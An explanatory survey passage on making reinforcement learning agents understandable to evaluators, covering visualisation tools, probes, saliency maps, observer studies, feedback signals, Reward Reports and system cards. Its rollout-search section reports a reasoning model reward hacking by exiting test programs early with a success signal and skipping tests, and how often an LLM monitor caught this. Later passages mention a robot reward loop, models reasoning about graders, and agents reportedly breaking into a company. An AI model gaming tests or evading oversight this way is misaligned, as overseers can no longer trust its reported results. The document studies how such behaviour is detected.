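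On six standard control tasks, each tested with three learning algorithms, REVEAL-IT scored higher in 11 of 18 comparisons and lower in seven, although it used 10% to 20% fewer training steps. The published scores have no uncertainty intervals, so some of these differences may be due to chance. All these experiments measure whether the method trains better agents, which a good schedule of tasks can do even if nobody understands the graphs.

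### What an outsider would need

The survey notes that, apart from PolicyExplainer, the visual interfaces it covers are designed for experts who are debugging. *AutoDOViz* (2023) similarly finds that the papers behind such tools acknowledge how hard deep reinforcement learning agents are for non-experts to interpret. The four tools also differ in what a developer would have to hand over:

| Tool | Finest detail | Material from the developer | Who tried it |
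|---|---|---|---|
| DQNViz | One move, with video | Full log of the test games, and checkpoints for the network views | Its authors, with deep learning experts |
| Vizarel | One moment of an episode | Episode logs and the replay buffer | No evaluation reported |
| RLInspect | One episode or update | One HTML file | Its authors, on one simple task |
| REVEAL-IT | One changed weight | Weights before and after each update, and returns for each task | Its authors, by the agents' scores |

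RLInspect is the easiest of the four tools to send to an evaluator, but the developer has already chosen what the file contains. DQNViz gives the evaluator far more freedom to look for problems, because anyone who knows the rules of Breakout can check a chart against the video. It is the best one to copy in a tool for outside evaluators, though somebody would have to rebuild the movement curves and search patterns for each new environment. Hilpert and colleagues studied lay viewers, but showed them videos of a robot rather than any of these tools.

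### Human concepts in AlphaZero's checkpoints

Weights and activations are easier to understand when researchers can connect them to ideas people already use. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy.

The researchers' main tool was a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict a concept from a network's activations. They used a conventional chess program to score a large set of positions for concepts such as material (the total value of each side's pieces) or king safety. They then ran the positions through a checkpoint of AlphaZero, recorded the activations in one layer, fitted the formula on some positions and tested it on others. They repeated this for every layer and many checkpoints, and charted when in training and in which layers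 each concept became predictable.

Many concepts became much easier to predict as training went on. In a separate analysis, the researchers predicted AlphaZero's own value estimates from human concepts. Material mattered early, while king safety and mobility became important later. The weight AlphaZero implicitly gave each piece also moved towards the values in chess textbooks. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games by different checkpoints and described a similar order. He found that the version from 16,000 training steps handled material crudely, the one from 32,000 steps handled it solidly, and the one from 64,000 steps handled king safety better.

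Probing gives an unusually clear answer to what an agent has stored, and a chess player can understand it without knowing machine learning. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. Material is a weighted count of pieces, so a formula could calculate it from the raw board without a trained network. A probe's score therefore means little until somebody compares it with the score of the same probe on the raw board or on an untrained copy of the network. The probe may also have found something that merely correlates with the concept, such as the stage of the game.

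A stronger test is to change the activations the probe relies on and check whether the agent's moves change as the concept predicts. The link to AlphaZero's value estimates and Kramnik's judgment of its play make the chess findings more convincing than probe scores alone. But probes can find only concepts that somebody thought to test, and an agent might have learned others that people have no name for.

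### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours an image by how strongly each part affects a network's output. Researchers have used such maps on game-playing agents for about a decade. *Graying the black box* (2016) describes earlier work that used them to compare a standard DQN with a different network design.

DQNViz shows which parts of the screen a network responds to at different stages of training. For each of the network's 160 filters (units that detect patterns in the image), it finds the screen the filter responds to most and highlights the pixels responsible. When the researchers ran the same stretch of play through copies of the network from different epochs, the highlights from early copies missed parts of the ball's path, while those from epoch 120 covered it. The patent suggests that the early agent missed the ball because it was "partially blind". It also interprets some highlights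 as the agent watching its tunnel through the bricks.

Those are claims about causes, but Ao and colleagues object that saliency maps rest on correlations. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested such claims in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, using editable versions of Atari games. If a Breakout agent has learned to attend to tunnels, moving the tunnel to the other side of the wall should move the highlight too, but it did not reliably do so. In Amidar, changing the displayed score affected the agent's performance, but the strength of the highlight on the score poorly predicted that effect.

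The three researchers also reviewed how other papers used saliency maps and found that most had drawn conclusions about an agent's behaviour without testing them experimentally. They recommend using the maps to form explanations and then testing those explanations separately. For the "partially blind" agent, a suitable test would be to move only the ball and check whether the early checkpoint chose a different action.

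Better maps can address part of the criticism. Many methods highlight anything that changes the network's output, even if it has little to do with the chosen action. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Explain Your Move*, designed maps that highlight only what matters specifically to that action. Chess players who saw these maps solved puzzles more accurately, which is evidence that the maps can direct people to useful parts of the board. But to learn why an agent acted, an evaluator would still have to edit the position and run the agent again.

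### Searching language-model rollouts

A language model's behaviour is already in words, but there is far too much of it to read. If each update uses 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, 1,000 updates produce about 8.2 million rollouts. Reading one a minute for eight hours a day would take a person more than 46 years. Reading a random sample helps only with common behaviour. If one rollout in 1,000 exploits a loophole, someone who reads 500 has about a 39% chance of seeing even one example.

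Developers therefore use other language models to read the rollouts. Docent, which the research organisation Transluce released in 2025, summarises and groups the transcripts of AI agents and lets users search them for a behaviour described in ordinary language. DQNViz also lets users search for patterns of paddle movements, but they have to specify the exact sequence in advance.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had GPT-4o read the rollouts of a more capable reasoning model as it learned to write code. This helped them discover two widespread forms of reward hacking. The model had learned to end the test program early with a success signal, and to make the program skip its tests. GPT-4o caught about 95% of these cases when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 60% when it could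 read only the actions and outputs.

An evaluator still needs to read the rollouts that a search tool flags. Suppose 100 of 100,000 rollouts exploit a loophole, and the tool flags 95% of those but also 1% of the rest. It then flags 95 rollouts correctly and 999 incorrectly. Reading all 1,094 is feasible, and an evaluator who instead reported every flag as a hack would overstate the number of hacks about elevenfold.

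When a search finds nothing, the evaluator needs to know how often it would find the behaviour if it were there. One way to measure this is to hide known examples of the behaviour among the rollouts and count how many the tool flags. If it misses half of them, an empty result is weak evidence that a rare behaviour is absent. The measurement is useful only if the examples resemble what the model might really do.

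## What people infer when they watch an agent learn

Developers mostly tried the visual tools themselves or with experts, so it is still unclear whether the tools would help an outsider understand an agent better. Researchers can measure this by comparing people who have a report on an agent's learning with people who don't. The report is understandable if the people who have it predict, judge or teach the agent better.

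In a prediction test for the cleaning robot, researchers could show both groups the robot at a fork and ask which way it will go. In a judgement test, they could ask how much of the task the robot has learned and compare the answers with the truth. In a teaching test, they could have both groups train a robot for an hour and then compare the robots. Asking people whether the report was clear isn't enough, because they can feel sure and be wrong.

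*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) measures people's judgement by mental model discrepancy, which is a person's estimate of how well a robot has learned a rule, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus the robot's actual performance on that rule. If a teacher's estimate is 0.8 and the robot's performance is 0.5, the discrepancy is +0.3, an overestimate. If another teacher underestimates the robot by 0.3, the average discrepancy is zero, which hides both errors.

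### What observers said about two learning robots

Before designing a report, it helps to know what people infer without one. Hilpert and colleagues investigated this in two studies in *Can You See How I Learn?*. Participants imagined themselves as teachers but could only watch. Feedback from them would have changed the robot's behaviour, and the researchers could not have separated what participants understood from what they caused.

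In the first study, nine people, five with some experience of reinforcement learning, watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake, a small grid with holes in it. They talked aloud while they watched, and the interviewer asked what was going on in the agent's "brain" and why it acted as it did. The researchers split the transcripts into 264 statements and found four common themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. The published counts for these themes add up to only 127, so they may not cover everything people said. People who watched six short clips made about three times as many statements as those who watched two full-length videos.

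The second study had 34 participants, recruited online, and two robots. One was the cleaning robot, which learns with a table of ratings. The other was a robot arm that pushed a box of medication across a table to a patient. It learned with DDPG, a method that uses neural networks and can choose movements of any size instead of picking from four. The researchers cut the video of each robot's training into an early, a middle and a late clip. After each clip, participants estimated in per cent how far the robot had learned the task. For each of the four themes, they also rated its relevance from 1 to 7 and answered an open question. With 34 people, six clips and four themes, this produced 816 answers, which the researchers divided into 1,105 statements:

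| Theme | What observers inferred | What some observers denied |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Completing the task, doing it quickly or safely, learning about the surroundings | That the robot had a goal |
| Knowledge | What the task is, how to do it, where things are | That it knew enough |
| Decision making | Trying things at random, relying on experience, aiming at an expected outcome | That it was making decisions |
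| Learning mechanisms | Exploring, getting feedback, reasoning | That it was learning |

On average, participants rated all four themes as relevant at every stage. Their explanations changed as the robot trained, and by the last clips hardly anyone mentioned that it lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings.

The second study is weaker evidence that people use these themes unprompted, because its questions named them. Someone who has to answer "what goals does the robot have?" will usually come up with a goal. The evidence that people raise the themes on their own comes mainly from the nine interviews. One investigator did most of the sorting and senior researchers reviewed the themes, but Hilpert and colleagues did not measure whether a second person would have sorted the statements the same way.

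However, people's tendency to describe the robots in human terms seems robust. For the second study, the researchers replaced the human-like figure on the lake with a cone-shaped robot and dropped the word "brain", but participants still wrote about robots that remembered and tried to understand. Only eight statements mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning.

Some of these inferences could mislead an evaluator. In the interviews, one observer inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the reward didn't include safety. An evaluator who believed this might expect the agent to be careful in a new environment too, even though it had avoided the holes only because they kept it from the exit.

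### Accurate averages and observers who saw no learning

The average estimates of progress rose from clip to clip for both robots. Participants rated the cleaning robot as the faster learner early on and the arm as the faster one later, and the robots' actual rewards followed the same pattern. This suggests that participants did not just assume a later clip would show a better robot. Yet some participants denied that a robot was learning at all, and one wrote, "I see no evidence of learning here".

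The average of observers' estimates can track a robot's actual progress even when some of the observers are badly wrong. Suppose eight of ten observers estimate the robot's progress in the three clips at 20%, 50% and 80%, and the other two at 0%, 0% and 60%. The averages rise steadily, from 16% to 40% to 76%, although two observers saw no progress in the first two clips. A robot taught by one of those two would not benefit from the average being accurate.

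The estimates and the denials may also concern different things. Hilpert and colleagues compared the estimates with the robots' rewards, which measure performance. Someone who equates learning with success can judge performance well and still deny that a failing robot is learning. The study is therefore good evidence that people can see from a video whether a robot is getting better at its task, but it doesn't show that they can recognise learning that has not yet changed the robot's behaviour.

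In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert and colleagues went back to these answers and found three recurring misunderstandings:

- Observers mistook exploration for aimless behaviour.
- Observers overlooked gradual improvement, or expected it to be permanent. One thought the robot had clearly gained knowledge and then lost it, because it made another error on its third attempt.
- Observers thought the robot had fixed on the wrong part of the task, such as avoiding furniture.

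The published summary gives examples of each but no counts, so it is unclear how common they were.

### The Insight signal

Hilpert and colleagues propose to correct these misunderstandings with a signal called Insight, modelled on the "aha" moment when a person suddenly sees a solution. It is the average absolute TD error over the last N moves:

Insight(t) = (|δ(t−1)| + |δ(t−2)| + … + |δ(t−N)|) / N

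In the simulation, N was 5. Suppose a new cleaning robot, with all its ratings at zero, cleans its first patch of dirt. The TD error is 0.5, and if the other errors in the window are zero, Insight is 0.1 for the next five moves. If the robot breaks a vase instead, the TD error is −1.0 and Insight is 0.2. The formula ignores the sign because the researchers wanted to show how much the robot is learning, and it can learn as much from a bad surprise as from a good one. Averaging keeps a one-move change visible long enough that a person could notice it.

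The researchers set five criteria for signals of this kind:

- **Relevance:** the signal addresses a misunderstanding that researchers have found in real people.
- **Interpretability:** it corresponds to an idea that people already use.
- **Faithfulness:** it reflects a relevant process inside the learning method.
- **Scalability:** it captures learning over both short and long periods, whatever the task.
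- **Generalisability:** it uses standard parts of reinforcement learning, so it can work with many kinds of agent.

The observer study supports the signal's relevance, and the simulation mainly tests its faithfulness. A single small grid provides little evidence about scalability or generalisability, and some methods, such as the group scoring common in language models, produce no TD error. Interpretability is also unproven because nobody has yet tested Insight on people, and Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge that such a test is needed.

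### What the simulation found

In the simulation's five runs of 300 episodes, Insight spiked after every reward and penalty early in training. The highest peaks came in the first 2,400 moves, before the rate of reward had visibly risen. A signal of hidden progress would be most useful to a teacher in this period.

The signal also continued after the robot had settled on a route. In some episodes, the robot collected all three rewards without breaking a vase, but Insight was still above zero, even on bare floor. Over successive episodes, the signal's peak moved from the exit back towards the start as the robot's value estimates changed. A teacher who saw the peak move could tell that the robot was still learning.

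By the last 100 episodes, Insight had faded across most of the grid but remained high around the vases. Hilpert and colleagues compare this to trauma but warn against taking the word literally. They suggest it could explain why a robot avoids an empty corner where an obstacle used to stand.

The simpler explanation is that the robot rarely goes there. Suppose breaking a vase and reaching the exit both end the episode, with rewards of −1 and +1, and the robot always approaches each from the same cell. With a step size of 0.1, the absolute TD error is 1.0 on the first visit and falls by 10% with each further visit. If the robot breaks the vase twice, the average error there is 0.95. If it reaches the exit 100 times, the average there is 0.10. The average is higher at the vase because the robot has had fewer chances to correct its estimate, not because it remembers the vase more strongly. A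 live display would also show nothing about the corner while the robot stayed away from it, so a teacher would need a saved map of earlier peaks.

Hilpert and colleagues suggest that a teacher could use the signal to decide when to step in. Once Insight fades, a robot that behaves badly needs help, while more teaching is of little use to one that behaves well. This rule fails when rewards are random. At the corridor exit that gives a reward of 0 or 2, the absolute TD error stays at about 1, so each visit adds about 0.2 to Insight, as much as a new robot's first visit to an exit that always gives a reward of 1. The signal therefore never fades, however long the teacher waits. The simulated grid had no random rewards, so the experiment could not reveal this problem. Also showing the signed average of the TD errors would help teachers spot such cases.

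### Robots with faces, gaze and coloured markers

*Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (Matarese and Sciutti, 2020) reports the closest thing to a human test of Insight. A humanoid robot, iCub, had to learn to point at a row of balls in a particular order, and 23 people gave it positive or negative feedback with a joystick. In one session the robot only pointed. In the other, its facial expression depended on the TD error, it looked at a ball before pointing, and it moved its hand around in mid-air when it was uncertain.

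In the session with pointing only, people on average began their feedback halfway through the movement. In the expressive session, they began while the robot was looking at the ball, before it pointed. They also found the expressive robot more human-like and more likeable.

In Matarese and Sciutti's experiment, people understood earlier which ball the robot was about to choose, which the researchers attribute mainly to its gaze. This result is narrower than their conclusion that an emotional response is enough to make a robot transparent to its teacher. The experiment did not test whether the face helped anyone judge what the robot had learned. The hesitant movement may also have done some harm. While the robot hesitated, people gave it negative feedback, strongly before a wrong choice but also slightly before a right one. If a robot learns from such feedback, showing its uncertainty could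 make it less likely to repeat correct actions.

Huang and colleagues tested a signal with a more specific meaning. Their robot learned to sort objects into three bins from a teacher's examples. It used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers which rewards would explain the teacher's choices. Whenever the teacher picked up an object, the robot indicated the bin it rated most likely.

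In an online version, 87 people taught a simulated learner two rules. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. Everyone taught once without the signal and then once with it. The researchers feared that the opposite order would reveal how the learner worked, and they tried to limit the effect of practice with a trial task and a quiz. There were three kinds of learner, and the signal affected each differently:

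| Learner | Teachers' judgement with the signal | Learner's final performance with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| No initial preference among rules | More accurate for both rules | No significant change |
| Strong initial preference for the nearest bin | No significant change | Better |
| Unable to take shape into account | More accurate for the outer ring | Worse |

A signal can therefore improve judgement without improving teaching, and the reverse. The learner that ignored shape could never master the outer-ring rule. The signal helped people discover this, though only after they had given the learner more examples, so the results for that learner were not a failure of the signal. An evaluator who wants to know an agent's limits would value this discovery more than a small improvement in performance.

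The researchers then repeated the task with a real robot and 17 students, using only the learner that preferred the nearest bin. The robot looked at the bin it expected, but nobody told the students what its gaze meant. Nine worked it out. The others thought the robot was watching where the object had come from or acknowledging the example. Among the nine who understood, the signal improved the learner's performance and made their judgement of the inner-ring rule more accurate. It had neither effect for the other eight. Almost nobody noticed that the speed of the robot's head movement showed its confidence. The groups were small, but the results suggest that developers should explain even a signal that seems natural.

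Plain markers can work very well. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 12 people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair by guiding it with their hands. The robot learned to imitate their corrections, not to maximise a reward. It kept several versions of its policy, each trained from different random starting weights, and compared the movements they proposed. The robot counted as confident where the versions agreed and unsure where they diverged.

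Each participant taught the robot under three conditions. In one, they could only watch it move. In another, a screen marked the points the robot planned to reach, in green for high confidence and red for low. In the last, a headset placed the markers in the real scene and a wristband squeezed the participant's wrist when the robot's confidence was low. Participants misread which chair leg the robot was working on in 35% of trials when they could only watch, but never with either display. The robot also learned to place the legs more accurately with either display.

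The headset and wristband led to the most accurate robot, but participants gave the screen the highest preference ratings, partly because the headset was heavy. A developer who asked only which display people liked would have chosen the less effective one. Habibian and colleagues also describe a study in which people spotted faulty robot movements equally well on a screen and in augmented reality, but preferred augmented reality.

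The review concludes from the wider literature that communicating what a robot has learned can improve teaching, increase trust and help people and robots adapt to each other. The chair experiment supports the claims about teaching and trust, but participants reported no more adaptation with the displays than without them. Habibian and colleagues also note that even the best current methods can confuse or mislead people. Most studies rely on questionnaires filled in afterwards, and it is unclear which real-time measures, such as eye movements or brain activity, would show that a person has understood.

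### Demonstrations with test questions

Another approach is to teach people how an agent behaves and test them along the way. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses the example of a delivery robot that loses 1 point for each move and 3 points for crossing a patch of mud. A viewer knows that moves and mud affect the score but not how many points the robot loses for crossing mud.

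In the first demonstration, the robot takes two extra moves to avoid the mud, so the viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two moves. In the next, avoiding the mud would take four extra moves and the robot drives straight through, so the penalty for mud is at most as large as the penalty for four. The viewer then predicts the robot's route in a new layout. If the prediction is wrong, the program shows the correct route, adds a demonstration aimed at the mistake and tests the viewer again. The program tracks many beliefs the viewer might hold and updates how likely each one is after every demonstration and answer.

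Lee and colleagues score the answers by regret, the reward the robot would lose if it followed the viewer's prediction instead of its best route. If a viewer predicts the four-move detour, which loses 4 points of reward, but the robot would cross the mud and lose only 3, the regret is 1. In a user study, their method reduced regret by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret measures people's predictions directly, without asking how well they think they understand.

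The robot in this example has already finished learning. A developer could explain an agent that is still changing by repeating the lesson for several checkpoints. Viewers might learn that an early version drove through mud freely and a later one took detours to avoid it. The method also assumes that viewers know everything about the robot's world except how it weighs penalties and rewards, which is rarely true of an outside evaluator.

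The evidence for verbal explanations is weaker. In *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023), 26 people set up a course for a robot and chose how it should move, such as clockwise around obstacles. Each person saw four versions of the robot, one for each combination of whether it followed their preference and whether it explained its choices. The explanations compared the chosen action with an alternative.

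In a study by Angelopoulos and colleagues, explanations alone did not significantly improve participants' ratings of how well they understood the robot. The robot that both followed their preference and explained itself got the highest ratings, but participants may have found it easier to understand because it did what they had asked. They rated how well they understood what the robot would do next but did not predict it, so the ratings can't show whether the explanations helped anyone understand what the robot had learned.

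### Do human-like signals make people trust an agent too much?

Critics of human-like signals can object that people will read too much into them. Someone who sees a robot have an "aha" moment may conclude that it has understood the task, when only a number in a table has changed. Hilpert and colleagues themselves warn that users may think the robot more capable or more sentient than it is, and that designers could use displays of distress or satisfaction to get more feedback out of people. They answer the worry about overtrust by saying that Insight is tied to the learning rule, so the robot cannot display insight without a real TD error.

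This reply deals with invented signals, but people can also misread an accurate one. The robot with the random exit would keep producing "aha" moments even with nothing left to learn. A cleaning robot that discovered it could collect reward repeatedly from the same patch of dirt would also produce a large "aha" moment, and the teacher might mistake this reward hacking for progress.

Huang and colleagues found some evidence of such misreading. In one version of their online experiment, the learner showed its actual best guess but always moved at the same speed, so people couldn't tell from its speed how unsure it was. People who taught this learner tended to overestimate how well it had learned the outer-ring rule. The researchers suggest that people may have assumed it was always confident.

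There is less evidence that human-like signals in particular cause overtrust. Participants saw the expressive iCub as more human-like, and they saw the robot that explained itself and followed their preferences the same way. Neither experiment tested whether people then relied on the robot when they shouldn't have. A rise in trust can also be justified. In the chair experiment, people trusted the robot more when they had the screen, and the robot had also learned the task more accurately.

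Removing human-like signals would not stop people from thinking of robots in human terms, since the observers in *Can You See How I Learn?* did so without any signal. But the chair experiment shows that coloured markers can greatly improve people's understanding without any display of emotion. The extra risk of using a face or an "aha" moment is hard to justify unless it works better than a plain display of the same information.

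An experiment could settle much of this by showing one group Insight as an "aha" signal, a second group the same number as a plain bar labelled "size of recent corrections", and a third group only the robot's behaviour. Each group would watch one robot that was still learning and another that had nothing left to learn but received random rewards, then predict how much each robot would improve with another 100 episodes. If the "aha" group expected more improvement from the second robot than the other groups did, the signal would have caused overtrust even though every spike came from a real TD error.

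## Written reports on what a system is learning to do

A reader can interpret an agent's signals correctly and still be wrong about whether the agent is doing well. The cleaning robot with the dirt loop is a failure despite its higher return, but a reader can only see this if someone has written down that the designers wanted a clean floor.

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, argue that written reports matter more in reinforcement learning than in other machine learning, because the main risks lie in the specification, meaning the designers' choice of rewards, actions and observations. In other machine learning, the main risks lie in a model's outputs, such as an unfair decision. If a company rewards a recommendation system for the time people spend on its site, the learning curve may rise for months. But people presumably visit to share and find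 things they value, and the curve doesn't measure whether they do. A written report can state the goal, the quantity that stands in for it, and the reason for choosing that quantity. Gilbert and colleagues wanted trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society organisations to read such reports, and they hoped third parties would audit the designers' choices and contest them in court.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (2024) adds that developers have their own reason to write these documents, because the documents help their development, compliance and quality teams communicate about risk.

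### Model cards and datasheets

Datasheets and model cards are older formats that cover part of this subject. According to *Rollout Cards* (2026), a datasheet documents why and how a dataset was collected, what it contains and how others may use it, while a model card documents a trained model's intended use, how its developers tested it and how well it did. Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation* points out that developers fill in both when they create the dataset or model, then leave them unchanged while the model becomes part of a system that keeps evolving.

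Gilbert and colleagues thought it would not be enough for a developer to issue a new model card with every version, partly because a model card has no place to record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would change their minds.

Suppose the cleaning robot's first card lists one broken vase per 100 episodes and its second lists 30. Both figures are right, but the designers cut the penalty for breaking a vase from 1.0 to 0.2 in between, and that change is on neither card. On one common route, the robot can break a vase on its first move and reach the exit on its fourth, or go around the vase and reach the exit on its tenth. With a discount factor of 0.95, the return for going around is 0.95⁹, or 0.63. The return for breaking the vase was 0.95³ − 1.0, or −0.14, under the old penalty and is 0.95³ − 0.2, or 0.66, under the new one. The robot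 has learned to break the vase because doing so now gives the higher return. A reader with only the two cards might blame the learning algorithm or suspect that the robot had lost its plasticity.

### The six parts of a Reward Report

A Reward Report is a document on what a system optimises for, and its designers are supposed to keep it up to date for as long as the system runs. Gilbert and colleagues intend it for any system that developers repeatedly retrain on new data, even if nobody calls it reinforcement learning. The template has 26 entries in six parts. The last column below imagines some answers for the cleaning robot:

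| Part | What the designers explain | Possible answers for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, who wrote the report, when this reward is in use, whom to contact | This reward applies from 1 March |
| Optimization intent | The goal, why they use learning instead of fixed rules, what they reward, what else they monitor, known failures | The goal is a clean floor with nothing broken. An earlier version collected reward repeatedly from one patch |
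| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, whom it affects, whether it explains its actions, how people can object | Residents can stop the robot and report damage |
| Implementation | How they built and weighted the reward, what they measure and how, the algorithm, the data and retraining, tricks with a surprisingly large effect | A camera detects dirt and may miss it in poor light |
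| Evaluation | Where they tested the system, the results, whether these carry over to real use, which standards apply | Tested only in simulation, always with the exit in the same corner |
| System maintenance | When they will revisit the report, what would trigger an earlier review, a log of changes | Review every month, and after any broken vase |

The entries on metrics are probably the most useful to an outside evaluator. The designers list the performance metrics that go into the reward and the oversight metrics that they monitor without rewarding, and they explain why they left the oversight metrics out of the reward. If a system scores well on its reward while an oversight metric gets worse, that is the same warning sign as a gap between the training reward and an independent test score.

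The template also covers effects that no test of the agent alone would reveal. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback. In a chatbot, control feedback is the model's choice of each word in response to the conversation so far. Behaviour feedback occurs when developers retrain the model on users' ratings. Exogenous feedback is a change in the world around the system, such as people searching the web or writing differently because chatbots exist. Designers can't put all these effects into a reward, so they must record in the template which ones they left out.

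A Reward Report is limited evidence of what an agent is learning, because it documents the goal its designers intended and the agent may have learned a different one. A robot that heads for the exit and one that heads for the exit's usual corner could have identical reports. None of the 26 entries requires a learning curve, an internal signal or results from several checkpoints, so an evaluator would need those as well.

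### The log of changes

Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between a Reward Report and other documentation. Each entry gives the date of a change, what prompted it and how it affects earlier assumptions. According to Hugging Face, the log is for both changes that designers make, such as new training data, and changes that users notice, such as harmful or unexpected responses.

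The best illustration is an invented one. Project Flow is a real testbed for traffic control, and Gilbert and colleagues imagined a deployment in which a trained controller advises self-driving cars near a freeway exit in Oakland, California. Its reward is higher when traffic moves at close to 25 metres per second, and lower when a car follows another by less than a second. The log goes like this:

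- In October 2020, the designers draft the first report, from simulation only.
- In January 2021, the system starts running on the road. The state transport department and two cities agree to review it about every six weeks.
- In February, the real system earns less reward than the simulation predicted. The designers lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres and retrain.
- In April, officials notice that the controller holds back diesel vehicles. They add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but leave the reward alone.
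- In May, they record a large fall in diesel traffic at the exit.
- In June, people in neighbouring Emeryville complain about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials consult the earlier entries, connect the two and set up a task force.

In June the system was still meeting its targets on the key performance metrics, so anyone who saw only those figures would have noticed nothing wrong. The officials found the cause because they had written down an oddity two months before anyone complained. A log also has to be accurate, and this invented report dates the first record of the diesel problem to February in one place and April in another.

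Gilbert and colleagues wrote two shorter histories of real systems. One covers MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota that has changed its software and interface many times since 1997. Until November 2014 it ranked films by predicted rating alone. Since then it has used a score equal to 0.9 times a film's rank by predicted rating plus 0.1 times its rank by recent popularity, with both ranks between 0 and 1. A film with ranks of 0.95 and 0.20 scores 0.875, and one with ranks of 0.92 and 0.80 scores 0.908, so the change would have moved the second film above the first. A researcher who compared recommendations from 2013 and 2015 without the history's entry on this change might conclude that users' tastes had changed.

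The other history covers DeepMind's MuZero and the game-playing programs that came before it. The reward entry is short because the reward is winning. The oversight metrics include whether human opponents improved, and the Go professional Fan Hui credited his games against AlphaGo with raising his world ranking from about 600 to 300 in three months. The entries on limitations and on the validity of the evaluations are blank.

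### BlenderBot 3 and its unanswered questions

Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and planned to improve it with feedback from its users. It was a favourable case for documentation by outsiders because Meta had published a paper, a model card and a logbook, and the chatbot's designers corresponded with Gilbert and colleagues about the report.

Some parts of the report are detailed. Users could give each message a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and after a thumbs down they chose a complaint from a list, such as "Rude or Inappropriate". Before release, paid testers had 15-message conversations with the bot and its predecessors. They rated the largest version of BlenderBot 3 knowledgeable 46.4% of the time, against 22.9% for BlenderBot 2.

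Unlike a model card, the report also questions whether these measurements are reliable. Users liked only about 4% of the largest version's messages and marked 1.15% as off topic. If 10% of the messages had in fact been off topic and users had reported only one in nine of them, the reported rate would be about the same. Gilbert and colleagues therefore warn that the bot may be far more unhelpful or inappropriate than its feedback suggests. Meta planned to train the bot on that feedback, so the missing complaints could affect what it learns next.

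Other questions had no public answer:

- How often would Meta retrain the model, and what would make it do so?
- How much would users' feedback count compared with the labels from paid workers?
- How would Meta update its detection of trolls once they learned to avoid it?
- What would trigger a new report? The designers had not specified this by January 2023.
- How did Meta measure the parts of the reward, and which engineering tricks had a large effect? Both entries are blank.

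The bot's goal was partly undecided. Gilbert and colleagues give three possibilities: a bot that keeps up a reasonable conversation, one that learns from its users, or some mixture that also stays within safety limits. They list likes and dislikes among the metrics, but their entry on the reward describes only the aim of minimising safety risk, so a reader can't tell how much a popular but risky answer would influence the next version.

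The changelog contains no changes to BlenderBot 3 and mostly describes a separate language model that Meta released in December 2022. This shows how hard it is for outsiders to keep a log of a system.

### What happened to the format

It is unclear how many developers adopted Reward Reports after 2023. Gilbert and colleagues planned a workshop at a conference on reinforcement learning and decision making, where they hoped participants would produce more examples and a list of improvements. On their project page, they advertise for interns to help develop the reports and say that many questions remain about which uses of reinforcement learning the format suits.

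Wider use faces at least two obstacles. Many of the most influential systems belong to private companies that face little regulation, so, as Hugging Face puts it, the burden of documentation falls on the public. The public could complete much of the template for BlenderBot 3 but couldn't answer questions about decisions that Meta had not disclosed. The format also requires continuous work. A team that followed the six-week schedule in the traffic example would have to check 26 entries almost nine times a year.

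*Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests a "policy card" that describes what a policy was trained on, where it is valid, what it optimises, which constraints it respects and how it should fail safely. The card is part of a maturity scale from 0 to 5. A system at level 0 has one environment, one seed and a reward curve. The policy card first appears at level 3, where a system is ready to run in "shadow mode", producing decisions that nobody acts on yet. Level 5 adds continual monitoring and the ability to replay incidents.

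Rollout cards document an agent's finished runs and the rules used to score them. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, succeeds in 40 and runs out of time in 20. Its reported success rate is 40% if the developer counts every attempt, but 50% if the developer drops the timeouts. A rollout card preserves the attempts and lists what the developer dropped, so a reader can apply the other rule. *Rollout Cards* presents this record as the one that other reporting standards depend on. A rollout card would not replace a Reward Report, because even a complete record of attempts does not explain why the designers chose the reward.

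### System cards for frontier models

The developers of frontier models publish a system card with most major releases, a long document on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) even has a dated change log. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 and revised it six days later, clarifying which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training. It also explained how one evaluation, a honeypot, related to training and to the incident in July in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. (A honeypot gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.)

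That clarification matters because a good score on a test that the developer used to guide training may mean only that the model learned to pass that kind of test. A good score on a test built afterwards is better evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI also added a warning that finding no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

The other revision concerns verbalised metagaming, where a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. This is closely related to what an agent is learning to aim for. A model that thinks about the grader may give the same answer as one that thinks only about the task.

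These log entries record changes to the card's description of the model. A Reward Report's log would also record changes to the reward, the environments and the training, along with the reasons for them.

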